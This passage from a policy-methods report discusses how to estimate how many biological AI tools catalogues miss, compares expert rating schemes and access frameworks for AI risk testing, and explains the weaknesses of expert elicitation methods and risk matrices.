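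Some omissions were due to lack of access to papers. Epoch AI's software could not retrieve 643 papers that had passed the abstract screening. Staff downloaded 478 of them by hand and excluded the remaining 165, which they would have had to buy individually. Because the excluded papers had passed the screening, they were much more likely to contain relevant models than a typical search result.

Language is another likely cause. The published search terms are all in English, although China is one of the two countries that together account for most of the catalogued models. A paper in Chinese with little or no English text would probably not match. *Are greenhouse gas fluxes lower from ley or perennial fallow*, a protocol for an environmental review, reports that a test of its English search terms missed an article in Danish that had only a short English abstract.

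Compilers of a catalogue can test their search by checking whether it finds items they already know belong there. For *Existing evidence on the impact of changes in marine ecosystem structure*, the reviewers listed 30 important articles and found 25 of them in one database and 29 across three sources. But they had revised the search terms to catch those articles, so the search probably did worse on articles they hadn't thought of. A search method that does well on average can also do worse in a particular review. *Optimal database combinations for literature searches in systematic reviews* found that two medical databases and Google Scholar together retrieved 96% of relevant references overall, but that a third of the reviews would have missed more than 5% of theirs.

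### Estimating the number missed

A list of known items can't show how many unknown ones exist. The overlap between two lists can, if the compilers worked independently, by the method that ecologists use for fish. Epidemiologists use it to count cases of disease that no register recorded. *No one data source captures all*, a study of maternal deaths in Indonesia, gives the simple formula:

N = (n₁ × n₂) / m

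Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two lists, m is the number of items on both, and N is the estimated total. A Belgian study, *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020*, uses a variant called Chapman's formula, which is less prone to exaggerate the total when the overlap is small:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

As an invented example, suppose list A has 800 tools, list B has 500, and 320 appear on both. The simple formula gives 800 × 500 / 320 = 1,250 tools in existence, and Chapman's gives 1,249. Together the lists contain 800 + 500 − 320 = 980 different tools, so about 270 are missing from both.

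This estimate is right only if being on one list makes a tool no more or less likely to be on the other. That is doubtful for biological tools, because a well-known tool with a much-cited paper is easy for everyone to find. The table continues the invented example with 2,000 tools in existence, half well known and half obscure. List A includes 70% of the well-known tools and 10% of the obscure ones, while list B includes 45% and 5%.

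| Invented example | In existence | On list A | On list B | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known tools | 1,000 | 700 | 450 | 315 |
| Obscure tools | 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 5 |
| All tools | 2,000 | 800 | 500 | 320 |

The totals for the two lists are the same as before, so the formula again gives 1,250, but the true number is now 2,000 and the lists have missed 1,020 tools rather than 270. Both compilers kept finding the same famous tools, and the large overlap this produced looks like good coverage. The compilers cannot tell from the totals alone which situation they are in.

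One remedy is to estimate the size of each group separately. In the example, this gives the correct answer of 1,000 for both groups, but the estimate for obscure tools, which compilers are most likely to miss, is less certain because it depends on only five matches. One more match would lower it to 833.

Dependence can also push the estimate up. If one list covers mostly older tools and the other mostly newer ones, few tools can appear on both, and this small overlap makes the formula overestimate how many are missing. A comparison of the Global Risk Index with Epoch AI's later catalogue would have both problems. The later catalogue starts in September 2024, while the index also includes earlier tools. Epoch AI also adapted its categories from the index and began with search terms that RAND Europe and CLTR supplied, so the two searches are likely to miss the same tools.

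Restricting the comparison to tools released in the same months would remove the first problem but not the second. Someone would also have to decide what counts as the same tool. Epoch AI instructed its language model to list official variants of a model as separate entries and to give unnamed models a placeholder. Each missed match raises the estimate. In the invented example, missing 20 of the 320 matches would raise it from 1,250 to 1,333.

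With three or more lists, statisticians can allow for some kinds of dependence between the lists, but the estimate varies with the model they choose. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* reports estimates of how many articles a medical literature review had missed. The estimate was 82 with one model and 127 with another.

A second list, compiled differently, would improve the estimate more than a more elaborate formula would. Researchers could compile it without consulting the existing catalogues, by asking working biologists in several countries which tools they use or by searching code repositories in Chinese as well as English. The estimate would still leave out tools that companies and states keep secret.

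## Other expert ratings of technologies, capabilities and whole AI systems

Experts can rate the tools in a catalogue one by one, as the Global Risk Index did for 57 tools. They can also rate a whole technology, a capability that many tools might share, or the general state of AI. These broader ratings can't identify a particular tool to test, but they can help a testing team decide which test to build, when to run it and what should happen after a worrying result.

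### Technologies and the steps they make easier

Del Castello and Willis (2025) studied eight disruptive life-science technologies for RAND in *Assessing the Impacts of Technology Maturity and Diffusion on Malicious Biological Agent Development Capabilities*. They used expert elicitation, a structured way to collect and combine experts' judgements, to rate each technology's maturity at the time and in the near term. They then related the ratings to the "biological agent creation pipeline", the sequence of steps needed to produce a biological agent. They are concerned that technologies that mature and spread could lower the barriers for groups without a state's resources.

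The link to the steps matters because a technology can mature quickly and still make little difference to a group whose main difficulty is at another step. As an invented example, suppose a group has to complete four steps, and its chances of success at each, if it has completed the earlier ones, are 90%, 90%, 10% and 50%. Its overall chance is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5, or about 4%. A technology that makes the first step certain raises the overall chance only to about 4.5%. A technology that raises the chance at the third step from 10% to 20% doubles the overall chance to about 8%, even though that step remains difficult.

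The method therefore needs two kinds of knowledge. Engineers and biologists can judge whether a technology works reliably outside the laboratory where it was invented. Judging which step would stop a small group requires knowledge of past weapons programmes and of the groups themselves, and few people have both. If the experts put the bottleneck at the wrong step, they will draw attention to the wrong technology, even if they rate its maturity accurately. Smith and colleagues argued in 2024 that nobody yet knew where the bottleneck was. Del Castello and Willis recommend that further research draw on a broader variety of experts, which would help if they included people who know the steps as well as people who know the technologies.

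Del Castello and Willis present the study as a demonstration of a repeatable method, so their ratings are better treated as a worked example than as a settled ranking. The ratings of near-term maturity are easier to check than the colours in the Global Risk Index, because checking a Red rating requires testing the tool. The maturity ratings are predictions, so in a few years anyone can compare them with what happened and see how good the experts' judgement was.

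A government could use such ratings to decide where to search for tools next. If experts expect a technology to mature soon, and it would make a difficult step easier, it makes sense to catalogue the AI tools that belong to it and assess those first. The ratings don't help the government choose among those tools.

### Functions of a virus

In February 2026, RAND's Adeline E. Williams and colleagues published *Developing a Risk-Scoring Tool for Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Design*. Their method scores five viral functions that someone might try to change with the help of AI, based on the impact of changing each function and the skill an actor would need to do it.

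Scores for functions should go out of date more slowly than scores for tools, because developers release new tools every month but the consequences of changing a given function stay much the same. The skill score is most likely to change, since better software can reduce how much the user has to know. Analysts repeating the scoring could keep most impact scores and concentrate on skill.

The two scores are also more useful when kept separate. Suppose that, on a scale from 1 to 5, one function scores 5 for impact and 2 for ease, while another scores 2 for impact and 5 for ease. Multiplying the scores compounds any errors in them and gives both functions 10, even though they should be tested differently. The high-impact function is difficult to change, so it is important to find out whether AI is making it easier. An uplift study could help, if the researchers can find a harmless task that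 resembles the real one. The low-impact function is already easy to change, so AI can add little, and an uplift study would probably find a small effect whatever tool the participants used.

A function's score doesn't show whether any existing tool can help to change it. A testing team would have to match functions to tools, perhaps by filtering a catalogue by task, and then judge from documents which of those tools work well. That last step is much the same job as the one done by the researchers who rated tools for the Global Risk Index, but the team would have a shorter list and a clearer idea of what to look for.

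### Capabilities that a test can measure

Pannu and colleagues go further towards specifying a test. They based their list of "capabilities of concern" on categories of dual-use research, meaning research that could do both good and harm, rather than on a panel's ratings. Scientists and US policymakers had already singled out these categories for risk assessment. For each one, Pannu and colleagues wrote what they call illustrative examples of what an AI model might be able to do. At the time, only one example had been fully realised and scientifically validated, and researchers had explored some of the others only on computers.

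Pannu and colleagues would define an evaluation by what a model can do, whichever pathogen is involved, whereas many existing biosecurity rules rely on lists of named pathogens. Lists make rules easy to follow, because an organism is either listed or not, but Pannu and colleagues object that lists adapt slowly and can give people an unwarranted sense of security. Biotechnology also increasingly uses parts of organisms to confer new traits, so a harmful design need not correspond to any listed organism. They would first test capabilities that might contribute to a pandemic, which match the category of research that US policy treats as most serious.

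This approach lets a testing team use the same specification for several tools, even if each needs its own version of the test. A protein design model and a genome model take different inputs, but the team can test whether each predicts the same property. Pannu and colleagues expect progress in different capabilities to be correlated to some degree and call for research on how strongly. The answer would affect how many tests a team needs. If tools that do well on one capability nearly always do well on another, a team could test for the one that is safer to measure and treat a strong result as a warning about the other.

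Pannu and colleagues also want evaluators to decide before the test what score would be unacceptable and what the developer would then have to do. Possible measures include restricting access to the model, removing hazardous knowledge from it or submitting it to a government review of its risks and benefits. Deciding this in advance makes it harder for a developer to reinterpret an unwelcome result.

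The list's categories were designed mainly with laboratory experiments in mind, so a danger that arises only from the speed and scale of software may not fit any of them. For example, saving an experienced team several months of work is a general benefit that could matter a great deal for misuse, but it is hard to place under one type of experiment. The list also ranks capabilities by their possible consequences and gives no estimate of how close existing tools are to having them.

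### Judging when a test becomes worthwhile

The US National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a consensus report by an expert committee, assesses how close AI tools are to solving three biological design problems of increasing difficulty. The committee concluded that existing tools could design simple biomolecules, some of them potentially harmful, but had serious limitations in modifying an existing pathogen to make it more dangerous, and could not design an entirely new virus capable of causing an epidemic. Somebody would still have to make and test any design in a laboratory, and the committee saw no sign that design software removed that obstacle.

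Much of this judgement depends on data. AlphaFold's developers could train it to predict protein structures using about 200,000 experimentally determined structures, according to the National Academies. No comparable dataset linked the genetic sequences of viruses to how they behave. Researchers had collected more than 15 million sequences of the virus that causes COVID-19, but had measured the relevant properties for only a small fraction of them. A model can't learn a relationship that is absent from its training data, however much computing power its developers have.

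The report therefore proposes a different way of scheduling tests, called "if-then" monitoring. A government watches for a particular kind of dataset and, if it appears, evaluates whether models have gained the corresponding capability. If they have, the government then watches what people do with it. Collecting biological data on a large scale takes money and time, and academic groups usually publish the result, so a new dataset is an early sign that is fairly easy to notice. *AI-Enabled Biological Design and the Risks of Synthetic Biology* (2026), a blog post on the report, describes the advantage as letting policy develop along with actual capabilities instead of reacting to hypothetical ones. The approach works less well for data that companies or states keep private.

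The committee names four developments to monitor. They are:

- models that accurately predict how pathogens spread and cause disease
- AI-enabled design of complete, self-replicating infectious agents
- designs that work without even minimal laboratory testing
- better automated laboratories run by AI

A survey of biological AI tools could pick up the first two from papers about new models. It could easily miss progress in automated laboratories, because that progress may come from better robots and general-purpose AI rather than specialised biological software.

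The National Academies state that their report is not a formal risk assessment, which would have to consider people's intentions as well as technical capability. For such an assessment, the committee points to a 2018 framework with four factors: how usable the technology is, how usable the result would be as a weapon, what an actor would need, and how far others could mitigate the harm. The two ratings in the Global Risk Index, for misuse-relevant capabilities and for maturity and availability, mostly correspond to parts of the first three factors, and neither directly measures the potential for mitigation. Two tools could therefore get the same colour even if doctors can already treat the harm that one might enable but not the harm that the other might.

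Consensus reports usually give a single agreed judgement, so readers can't see whether the members were nearly unanimous or had to compromise. A testing team would want to know which of the three conclusions the members argued about most. The judgement is also from early 2025, so it can't replace an assessment of tools released since then. But because the committee explained which data were missing, a later group can check whether those data now exist before it starts rating.

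### Risk levels that set the terms of access

It is easier to decide in advance how to respond to a test result if a scale of responses already exists. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation that also works on biological threats, proposed one in January 2026. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) assigns tools to four levels based on their misuse-relevant capabilities, from very low to high, and links each level to conditions of access.

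A developer can provide the full model, including its code, training data and weights (the numerical values the model learned in training). Or it can keep the model on its own computers and let people send requests through an application programming interface (API). With an API, the developer can monitor use and refuse suspicious requests, which nobody can do once the full model is on somebody else's computer.

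| Risk level | Who may obtain the full model | Who may use the tool through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2 (low) | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3 (medium) | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason for access | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4 (high) | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason for access |

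From level 2 upwards, the conditions for using a model through an API are the same as those for obtaining the full model one level lower. So if a developer is unsure whether a tool belongs in level 2 or level 3, a test could determine whether its API is open to the public or only to people who have identified themselves.

The table also shows why a single rating for availability can mislead. An API can make a tool easier to use for people with little technical training, because they don't need suitable hardware or the skill to install the software. On a scale that measures only ease of use, it would look more dangerous than a tool that people have to download and set up. But Carter and Butchello treat API access as safer because it allows oversight. Both views are reasonable, so a survey would do better to record ease of use and the developer's control separately.

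Ideally, a developer would determine a tool's level through a full risk assessment with biosecurity experts. Carter and Butchello accept that many developers have neither the expertise nor the money for this, so they offer a simpler guide. It lists possible misuse scenarios for eight categories of tools and three factors that could justify a higher level: the developers used new experimental data, the tool can produce designs unlike anything known, and the tool works across a wide range of organisms.

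A tool can sit at a low level partly because nobody has examined it, which is a problem for anyone using the levels to choose what to test. The level 4 example is a model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens, whose predictions its developers have validated by experiment. The level 2 example is a biological foundation model that works across many domains of life, but its description notes that nobody has validated it by experiment. Stricter access for validated tools makes sense, because validation is good evidence that a tool works. But a testing team that took only tools from levels 3 and 4 would miss the broad model, even though testing it might reveal more than another test of a tool whose performance is already on record.

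The framework draws on expert opinion, but no panel rated individual tools for it. Carter and Butchello conducted six interviews for case studies of managed access and interviewed 15 people about an early version of the framework. They then collected comments on a full draft, partly in a virtual workshop in September 2025. They adapted the misuse scenarios from the Global Risk Index, and two of the index's authors, Toby Webster and Cassidy Nelson, commented on the draft. The shared scenarios make it easier to carry a rating from one scheme to the other, but high ratings in both are weaker confirmation than high ratings from two independent assessments.

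### Surveys of general-purpose AI

For general-purpose AI, the broadest expert rating comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that advises its member countries on policy. The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, released in June 2025, compare AI with human abilities on nine scales:

- vision
- language
- creativity
- problem solving
- social interaction
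- knowledge, learning and memory
- critical thinking and metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking)
- handling physical objects, which the OECD calls manipulation
- robotic intelligence

Each scale has five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, such as retrieving information with a search engine, and level 5 means that AI can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. The rating is the highest level at which AI performs robustly and reliably. In the first edition, all nine ratings were between level 2 and level 3.

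Experts contributed at several stages over five years. According to the OECD, a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists helped develop the scales, and 25 other researchers reviewed them in late 2024. Some reviewers judged whether the framework was comprehensive, while others examined scales in their own fields. The experts also decided which existing tests were relevant and filled the gaps where there were none. They gave estimates even without solid measurements, particularly for the upper levels.

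As a result, the same rating can be based on very different evidence. Researchers have decades of benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for language and vision but no formal assessments for creativity or social interaction, so a 3 for language may summarise many test results, while a 3 for creativity would be largely an opinion. A testing team can use both if each rating comes with a note of its basis. New tests would add most where evidence is missing, and the OECD intends to use these gaps to guide its work. It planned a workshop in 2026 to discuss which levels need new tests or competitions, with development to begin in 2027. It also planned a monthly survey of experts from 2026 on capabilities that public benchmarks do not cover.

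The indicators describe the state of the art across all AI, including chatbots, robots and older rule-based software, and there may be no single system with all the abilities at the rated levels. They therefore cannot show which model to test. They also aren't ratings of danger, because the OECD chose the nine abilities for their relevance to work, education and daily life. A team interested in harmful manipulation of people, for example, would have to combine the scales for language and social interaction and then ask separately how somebody might misuse those abilities.

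The ratings also went out of date quickly. The experts settled them in November 2024, seven months before publication, and developers have since replaced the leading models of that time. The OECD planned a first update for the beginning of 2026, and its *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* lists keeping the indicators up to date as one of the team's two priorities for that year.

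Rating individual models from documents would in any case be less useful here than in biology. Most general-purpose models accept plain text, so a team can put one set of questions to all of them, and most of the expense is in creating the test. Suppose a new benchmark costs 100 units to build and 1 unit to run on each model. Running five existing benchmarks on another model costs 5 units, while building a benchmark for another risk area and running it on 20 models costs 120. Now suppose a biological test also costs 100 units to build, but 40 more to adapt to each tool. Using it on 20 tools costs another 800. These figures are invented, but they show why choosing among tools saves a lot of money in biology, while the choice among risk areas matters more for general-purpose AI.

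Red-teaming and uplift studies take a lot of people's time for any kind of model, so a team still has to choose which general-purpose models to study this way. It can usually base that choice on benchmark results, which are better evidence than a rating of the documentation. But benchmarks help only in areas where somebody has built a good one. Experts advising on general-purpose AI should be asked how serious each risk is and whether existing tests would detect it. A serious risk without an adequate test is a strong candidate for new spending, while a risk with a good benchmark may only need somebody to run the benchmark.

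The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, which covers the most advanced models, a company first identifies its model's systemic risks, meaning those that could cause harm on a large scale. It then analyses each risk, partly by evaluating the model, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others itself.

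The risks a company identifies at the start therefore determine what it evaluates. Missing a risk at this stage can do more damage than missing a tool in a biological survey, because a missed tool is only one untested tool, while a company that misses a risk may release several models without testing any of them for it. Companies also have an interest in a short list, since each added risk means more work and perhaps an unwelcome result. The four compulsory risks limit this problem, and an independent expert survey could limit it further by giving regulators a list to compare with the company's. The code would do little for most specialised biological tools, because it covers only general-purpose models, and Pannu and colleagues note that the AI Act exempts models used exclusively for scientific research.

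| Source | What it rates or ranks | Who makes the judgement | Scale | Testing decision it can inform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Risk Index, as described by Zakaria | 57 biological AI tools | Researchers at RAND Europe and CLTR | Two ratings, combined into Red, Amber or Green | Which tools to examine first |
| Del Castello and Willis | Eight life-science technologies | Experts, through structured elicitation | Current and near-term maturity, linked to steps in the pipeline | Which technologies to search for tools |
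| Williams and colleagues | Five viral functions | RAND researchers | Impact and required skill | Which functions and barriers a test should address |
| Pannu and colleagues | AI capabilities of concern | The paper's authors, drawing on US research policy | Categories, with the highest consequences first | Which evaluations to build first |
| National Academies | Three biological design problems | An expert committee, by consensus | Descriptions of current capabilities and limits | When new data or capabilities justify a test |
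| Carter and Butchello | Biological AI tools | Developers, ideally with biosecurity experts | Four risk levels | What should happen to access after a test |
| OECD | The state of AI in nine human abilities | Computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists | Five levels for each ability | Where new benchmarks are needed |
| EU code of practice | Systemic risks of a general-purpose model | The company that develops the model | Whether a risk is systemic, then whether it is acceptable | Which risk areas to evaluate |

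## How far expert ratings can be trusted

Every scheme in the table above depends on somebody's judgement, and even experts can misjudge how much they know. Researchers in other fields have developed structured procedures to reduce such errors. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, by Soares, Colson and colleagues, compares five of them for use in healthcare, including a modified Delphi method, the IDEA protocol and Cooke's classical model. These three differ mainly in how much the experts talk to each other and how the organisers combine their answers.

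### Three ways to question a panel

In a Delphi study, the experts usually don't meet. A facilitator sends each of them a questionnaire, collects the answers and returns an anonymous summary, often including the experts' reasons. The experts then answer again, and may change their answers. After a fixed number of rounds, or once the answers stop changing, the facilitator reports the median or average. Anonymity makes it easier to contradict a senior colleague. But answers tend to converge whether or not the majority is right, because an expert who is the only one to spot a problem may give way after seeing that everyone else disagrees.

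The IDEA protocol takes its name from its four steps: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* recommends it to conservation researchers, who mostly consult experts informally, perhaps because many structured procedures cost too much. It works as follows:

1. Investigate: each expert studies the question and answers privately, giving the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best estimate, and their confidence that the truth lies in that range.
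2. Discuss: the facilitator shows everyone the answers without names, and the group talks about what the question means and what the evidence is.
3. Estimate: each expert privately gives a second answer.
4. Aggregate: the facilitator combines the second answers by calculation, often as a simple average.

The discussion is mainly for finding misunderstandings, and the raters don't have to agree. For example, one rater might call a tool hard to obtain because its website requires registration, while another knows that anyone can register in a minute. The discussion would settle that, but the two could still disagree about what the tool can do, and their second answers would record that disagreement.

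Roger Cooke's classical model adds a test of the experts. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) describes how the analyst mixes the questions of interest with "seed" questions from the same field. The analyst knows the answers to the seed questions, or will soon learn them, but the experts don't. For every question, each expert gives three numbers that they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. For example, an expert asked what score a new tool will get on a benchmark might answer 40, 60 and 75.

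The three numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If the expert's calibration is good, the true answers to the seed questions should fall into the intervals in about those proportions. The analyst counts where they fell and calculates the mismatch, D:

D = s₁ ln(s₁ / 0.05) + s₂ ln(s₂ / 0.45) + s₃ ln(s₃ / 0.45) + s₄ ln(s₄ / 0.05)

calibration score = probability that a chi-squared variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds 2 × M × D

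Here s₁ to s₄ are the shares of true answers in the four intervals, and M is the number of seed questions. The score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. With ten seed questions, the best possible score is 0.83, because ten answers can't divide exactly into the expected proportions. An expert would score about 0.002 if three true answers fell below their range, three fell above it, and the other four were split evenly around their middle number.

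An expert could get a good calibration score by giving ranges too wide to be useful, so there is a second score for how informative the answers are:

information score = 0.05 ln(0.05 / r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45 / r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45 / r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05 / r₄)

In this formula, r₁ to r₄ are the shares of the plausible range that the four intervals cover. For a percentage between 0 and 100, the answers 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, while the narrower 5, 15 and 25 score 1.21. The analyst averages this score over the questions.

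Each expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score, but experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. The panel's answer is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. Calibration affects the weights far more than information does, because calibration scores can differ by a factor of hundreds or more within a panel. If one expert scored 0.83 for calibration and 0.55 for information, and another scored 0.002 and 1.21, the first would get more than 99% of the weight.

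The classical model would be awkward for a survey that rates tools Red, Amber or Green. Hanea and Nane note that its version for questions with discrete answers has rarely been used, and they advise writing seed questions in exactly the same format as the questions of interest. A survey would therefore have to ask for quantities, such as the percentage of biology graduates who could get a tool running within a day. The seed questions would also have to be about harmless performance, because few answers about misuse are known. An expert who predicts benchmark scores well may not be as good at judging what a malicious user could do.

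### How well performance weights work

Tests with seed questions give a good reason not to take experts' confidence at face value. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reviewed 530 experts and found that about three-quarters had calibration scores below 0.05, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation for their misses. Hanea and Nane report almost the same share, 73%, for 322 experts in studies from before 2006. These experts had passed a selection process and were answering questions from their own fields.

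It is harder to show that weighting the experts by performance solves the problem, because the true answers to the questions of interest usually remain unknown. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) therefore used the seed questions, whose answers are known, both to set the weights and to test them. They analyzed 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015, with panels of 4 to 21 experts who each answered 7 to 17 seed questions. They set the weights on about 80% of a study's seed questions, tested the weighted panel on the rest, and repeated this for every such split. They scored the panel by multiplying its calibration score by its information score.

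| Test | Number of comparisons | Performance weights beat equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weights set and tested on the same questions (Colson and Cooke) | 33 | 32 |
| Weights tested on questions held back (Colson and Cooke) | 33 | 26 |
| The same test with more studies (Cooke and colleagues) | 49 | 42 |

The second and third rows are the better evidence. They overlap, because the 49 studies include the earlier 33. If weighting made no difference, the probability of 26 or more successes out of 33 would be about 0.001.

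The advantage of weighting comes from narrower ranges. On the held-back questions in the 49 studies, the weighted panels were slightly less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones, with average scores of 0.43 and 0.54 respectively. But Colson and Cooke found that weighting roughly doubled the information score, which corresponds to ranges about half as wide. Narrower ranges are more useful to a team that needs to estimate a quantity than to one that only wants to know which of two tools looks more dangerous.

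Earlier tests had mixed results. Colson and Cooke describe one in which Robert Clemen left out one seed question at a time in 14 studies. Performance weights did better in 9 of them, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng later used the same approach on 28 studies and then on 40, and found a significant advantage only in the first analysis.

Cooke objects that leaving out one question is unfair to performance weights. In his example, one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%. The coin has landed heads and tails equally often, so the experts deserve equal weight. If the analyst leaves out one tail, the first expert looks four times as good as the second. The weighted panel then gives tails a 32% chance, even though the left-out result it has to predict is a tail. The objection is sound, but Cooke invented the method and co-wrote both studies in the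 table, so a test by researchers with no stake in the method would be stronger evidence than another by its supporters.

Experts' weights can also vary widely with the choice of seed questions. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues tried all 560 ways of choosing 13 questions to set the weights. Eight experts received some weight in at least one of these trials, and for seven of them, the weight ranged from 0% to 100%. They conclude that the evidence supports the method in general but does not validate any particular set of weights.

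The differences between experts are mostly real. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times to create imaginary experts, each with a random mix of the real experts' answers. If only luck separated the real experts, their average calibration should have exceeded the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. By their estimate, luck alone might be enough to explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies.

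A survey could get much of the benefit of performance weighting without the seed questions it requires. Cooke and colleagues compared three ways of producing a single best estimate. When they averaged the experts' middle numbers, the typical error was 1.46 times as large as when they combined the experts' full distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as when they combined them with performance weights. They appear to have set the performance weights on the same questions they used to measure error, which would exaggerate the benefit of those weights. Even without correcting for this, most of the improvement came from asking experts for ranges and combining their full distributions.

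### How far apart experts are on biological risk

Among the AI surveys, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes its procedure most clearly. It converts the results of capability tests into estimates of risk for general AI systems and one narrow scenario, in which a lone attacker or very small group causes an epidemic. Righetti built a model with six parameters, estimated each one, and then asked six subject experts and five "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting, to do the same.

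The procedure was close to a two-round Delphi study. Participants were advised to spend about five hours. They read a draft of Righetti's reasoning, gave a low and a high estimate (the 5th and 95th percentiles) for each parameter, saw the model's resulting estimate, and could then give a different final judgement. Righetti circulated a summary of the results and reasons, and participants could revise their answers. The group figures are medians, so every participant counted equally.

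Among the other surveys, Del Castello and Willis used structured expert elicitation, a family of methods that includes Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's model. The National Academies relied on consensus, the OECD on expert review, and Carter and Butchello on interviews. The slides and summaries of the Global Risk Index don't specify what procedure its raters followed.

Righetti's participants estimated the annual probability of such an epidemic today, then estimated it again assuming that an AI system had crossed two capability thresholds and no new safeguards were in place.

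| Source of estimate | Today | With the more capable AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Six subject experts | 0.2% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.08% to 4.3%) |
| All 11 participants | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |

The central estimates are close, but the ranges are very wide. The experts' range for today runs from one epidemic in 10,000 years to one in 100 years. With the more capable AI system, their range for expected deaths per year runs from 500 to 550,000. Individual participants also disagreed more than the group figures suggest. For some parameters, one person's entire range lay above another's.

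Righetti's method of combining the answers may hide part of this disagreement. Cooke and colleagues warn against averaging experts' percentiles. If one expert's range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging gives 5 to 6, a range neither expert believes. Righetti took medians of the percentiles instead, but medians can have the same effect when ranges don't overlap.

Agreement between the participants and Righetti is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they had read Righetti's reasoning first. Righetti acknowledges the trade-off between informing people and anchoring them (pulling their answers towards a number they have already seen). The report cites a larger survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which participants made their forecasts without seeing Righetti's estimates.

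Experts who disagree widely about the total risk can still rank tools the same way. If one expert puts the risk from two tools at 0.01% and 0.1%, and another puts it at 1% and 10%, they differ a hundredfold on each tool but agree on which to test first. Righetti's participants did not compare tools, so their answers cannot show how often this happens. But experts who disagree about which step is hardest for an attacker could well rank the tools differently.

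Righetti's results are a reason to ask experts about capability rather than harm. The group's range covered about a factor of ten for the number of people able to carry out the technical work, a hundred for the probability of an epidemic and a thousand for expected deaths. The questions became harder as the answers depended on more assumptions about the world. Questions about what a tool can do and who can get it are nearer the easier end, although raters must still guess when the documents don't give the answer.

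### When two ratings become one colour

Even accurate ratings can produce a wrong ranking if the organisers combine them badly. Many organisations use a risk matrix, a grid that turns a rating for likelihood and a rating for severity into a priority. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, analysed the mathematics of such grids and identified four problems:

- Typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%.
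- They can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating.
- Their categories are not a sound basis for dividing resources among countermeasures.
- The categories need subjective interpretation, so two users may give opposite ratings to the same risks.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats one of Cox's examples of the second problem, in which a matrix based on a US military standard ranks two environmental hazards in the wrong order.

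The same thing can happen with a survey of AI tools. Suppose a tool's capability and availability each have a true value between 0 and 1, and its risk is their product. The raters divide each scale into thirds, number the thirds 1 to 3 and multiply the two numbers.

| Tool | Capability | Availability | Score from bands | True product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.35 | 0.35 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.90 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 0.27 |
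| C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 0.36 |
| D | 0.35 | 0.85 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 0.30 |

Tool A scores higher than tool B, although B is more than twice as dangerous. A is just inside the middle band on both scales and B is just outside it on one, and the bands exaggerate these small differences. A and C get the same score, although C is three times as dangerous as A.

Practitioners defend matrices by arguing that nobody needs an exact ranking to set priorities. Julian Talbot (2018), who writes a blog on risk management, says matrices bring some consistency to setting priorities and focus decision-makers on the most important risks. He adds that the discussion they provoke is sometimes more useful than the rating, but accepts that inexperienced or biased users can get misleading results.

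This defence can be tested on the same invented scales, with 900 tools spread evenly over all combinations of capability and availability, so that each of the nine cells of the grid contains 100. A team that examines every tool with a score of 6 or 9 will examine 300. A tool with a lower score can have a true product of at most 0.44, which it reaches at the top of the middle band on both scales. The team will therefore examine all of the roughly 176 tools above 0.44. The bands work well here, although the team will also examine some less dangerous tools.

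Expert scores work less well when the team can examine fewer tools. If it can examine only the 100 tools with the top score of 9, it will miss about 9 of the 90 most dangerous. The scores are also little help in deciding which order to test tools in, since tools with a score of 6 have true products anywhere from 0.22 to 0.67.

The defence fails when more capable tools are harder to get. Cox warns that when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, a matrix can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than choosing at random. Tools B, C and D fit this pattern, because their availability falls as their capability rises. C is the most dangerous of the three, but a team that examines only tools scoring 6 or more would choose D and leave out C. The analysis of the 57 tools in the Global Risk Index found no correlation between capability and accessibility, so the index is probably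 closer to the evenly spread example than to this one.

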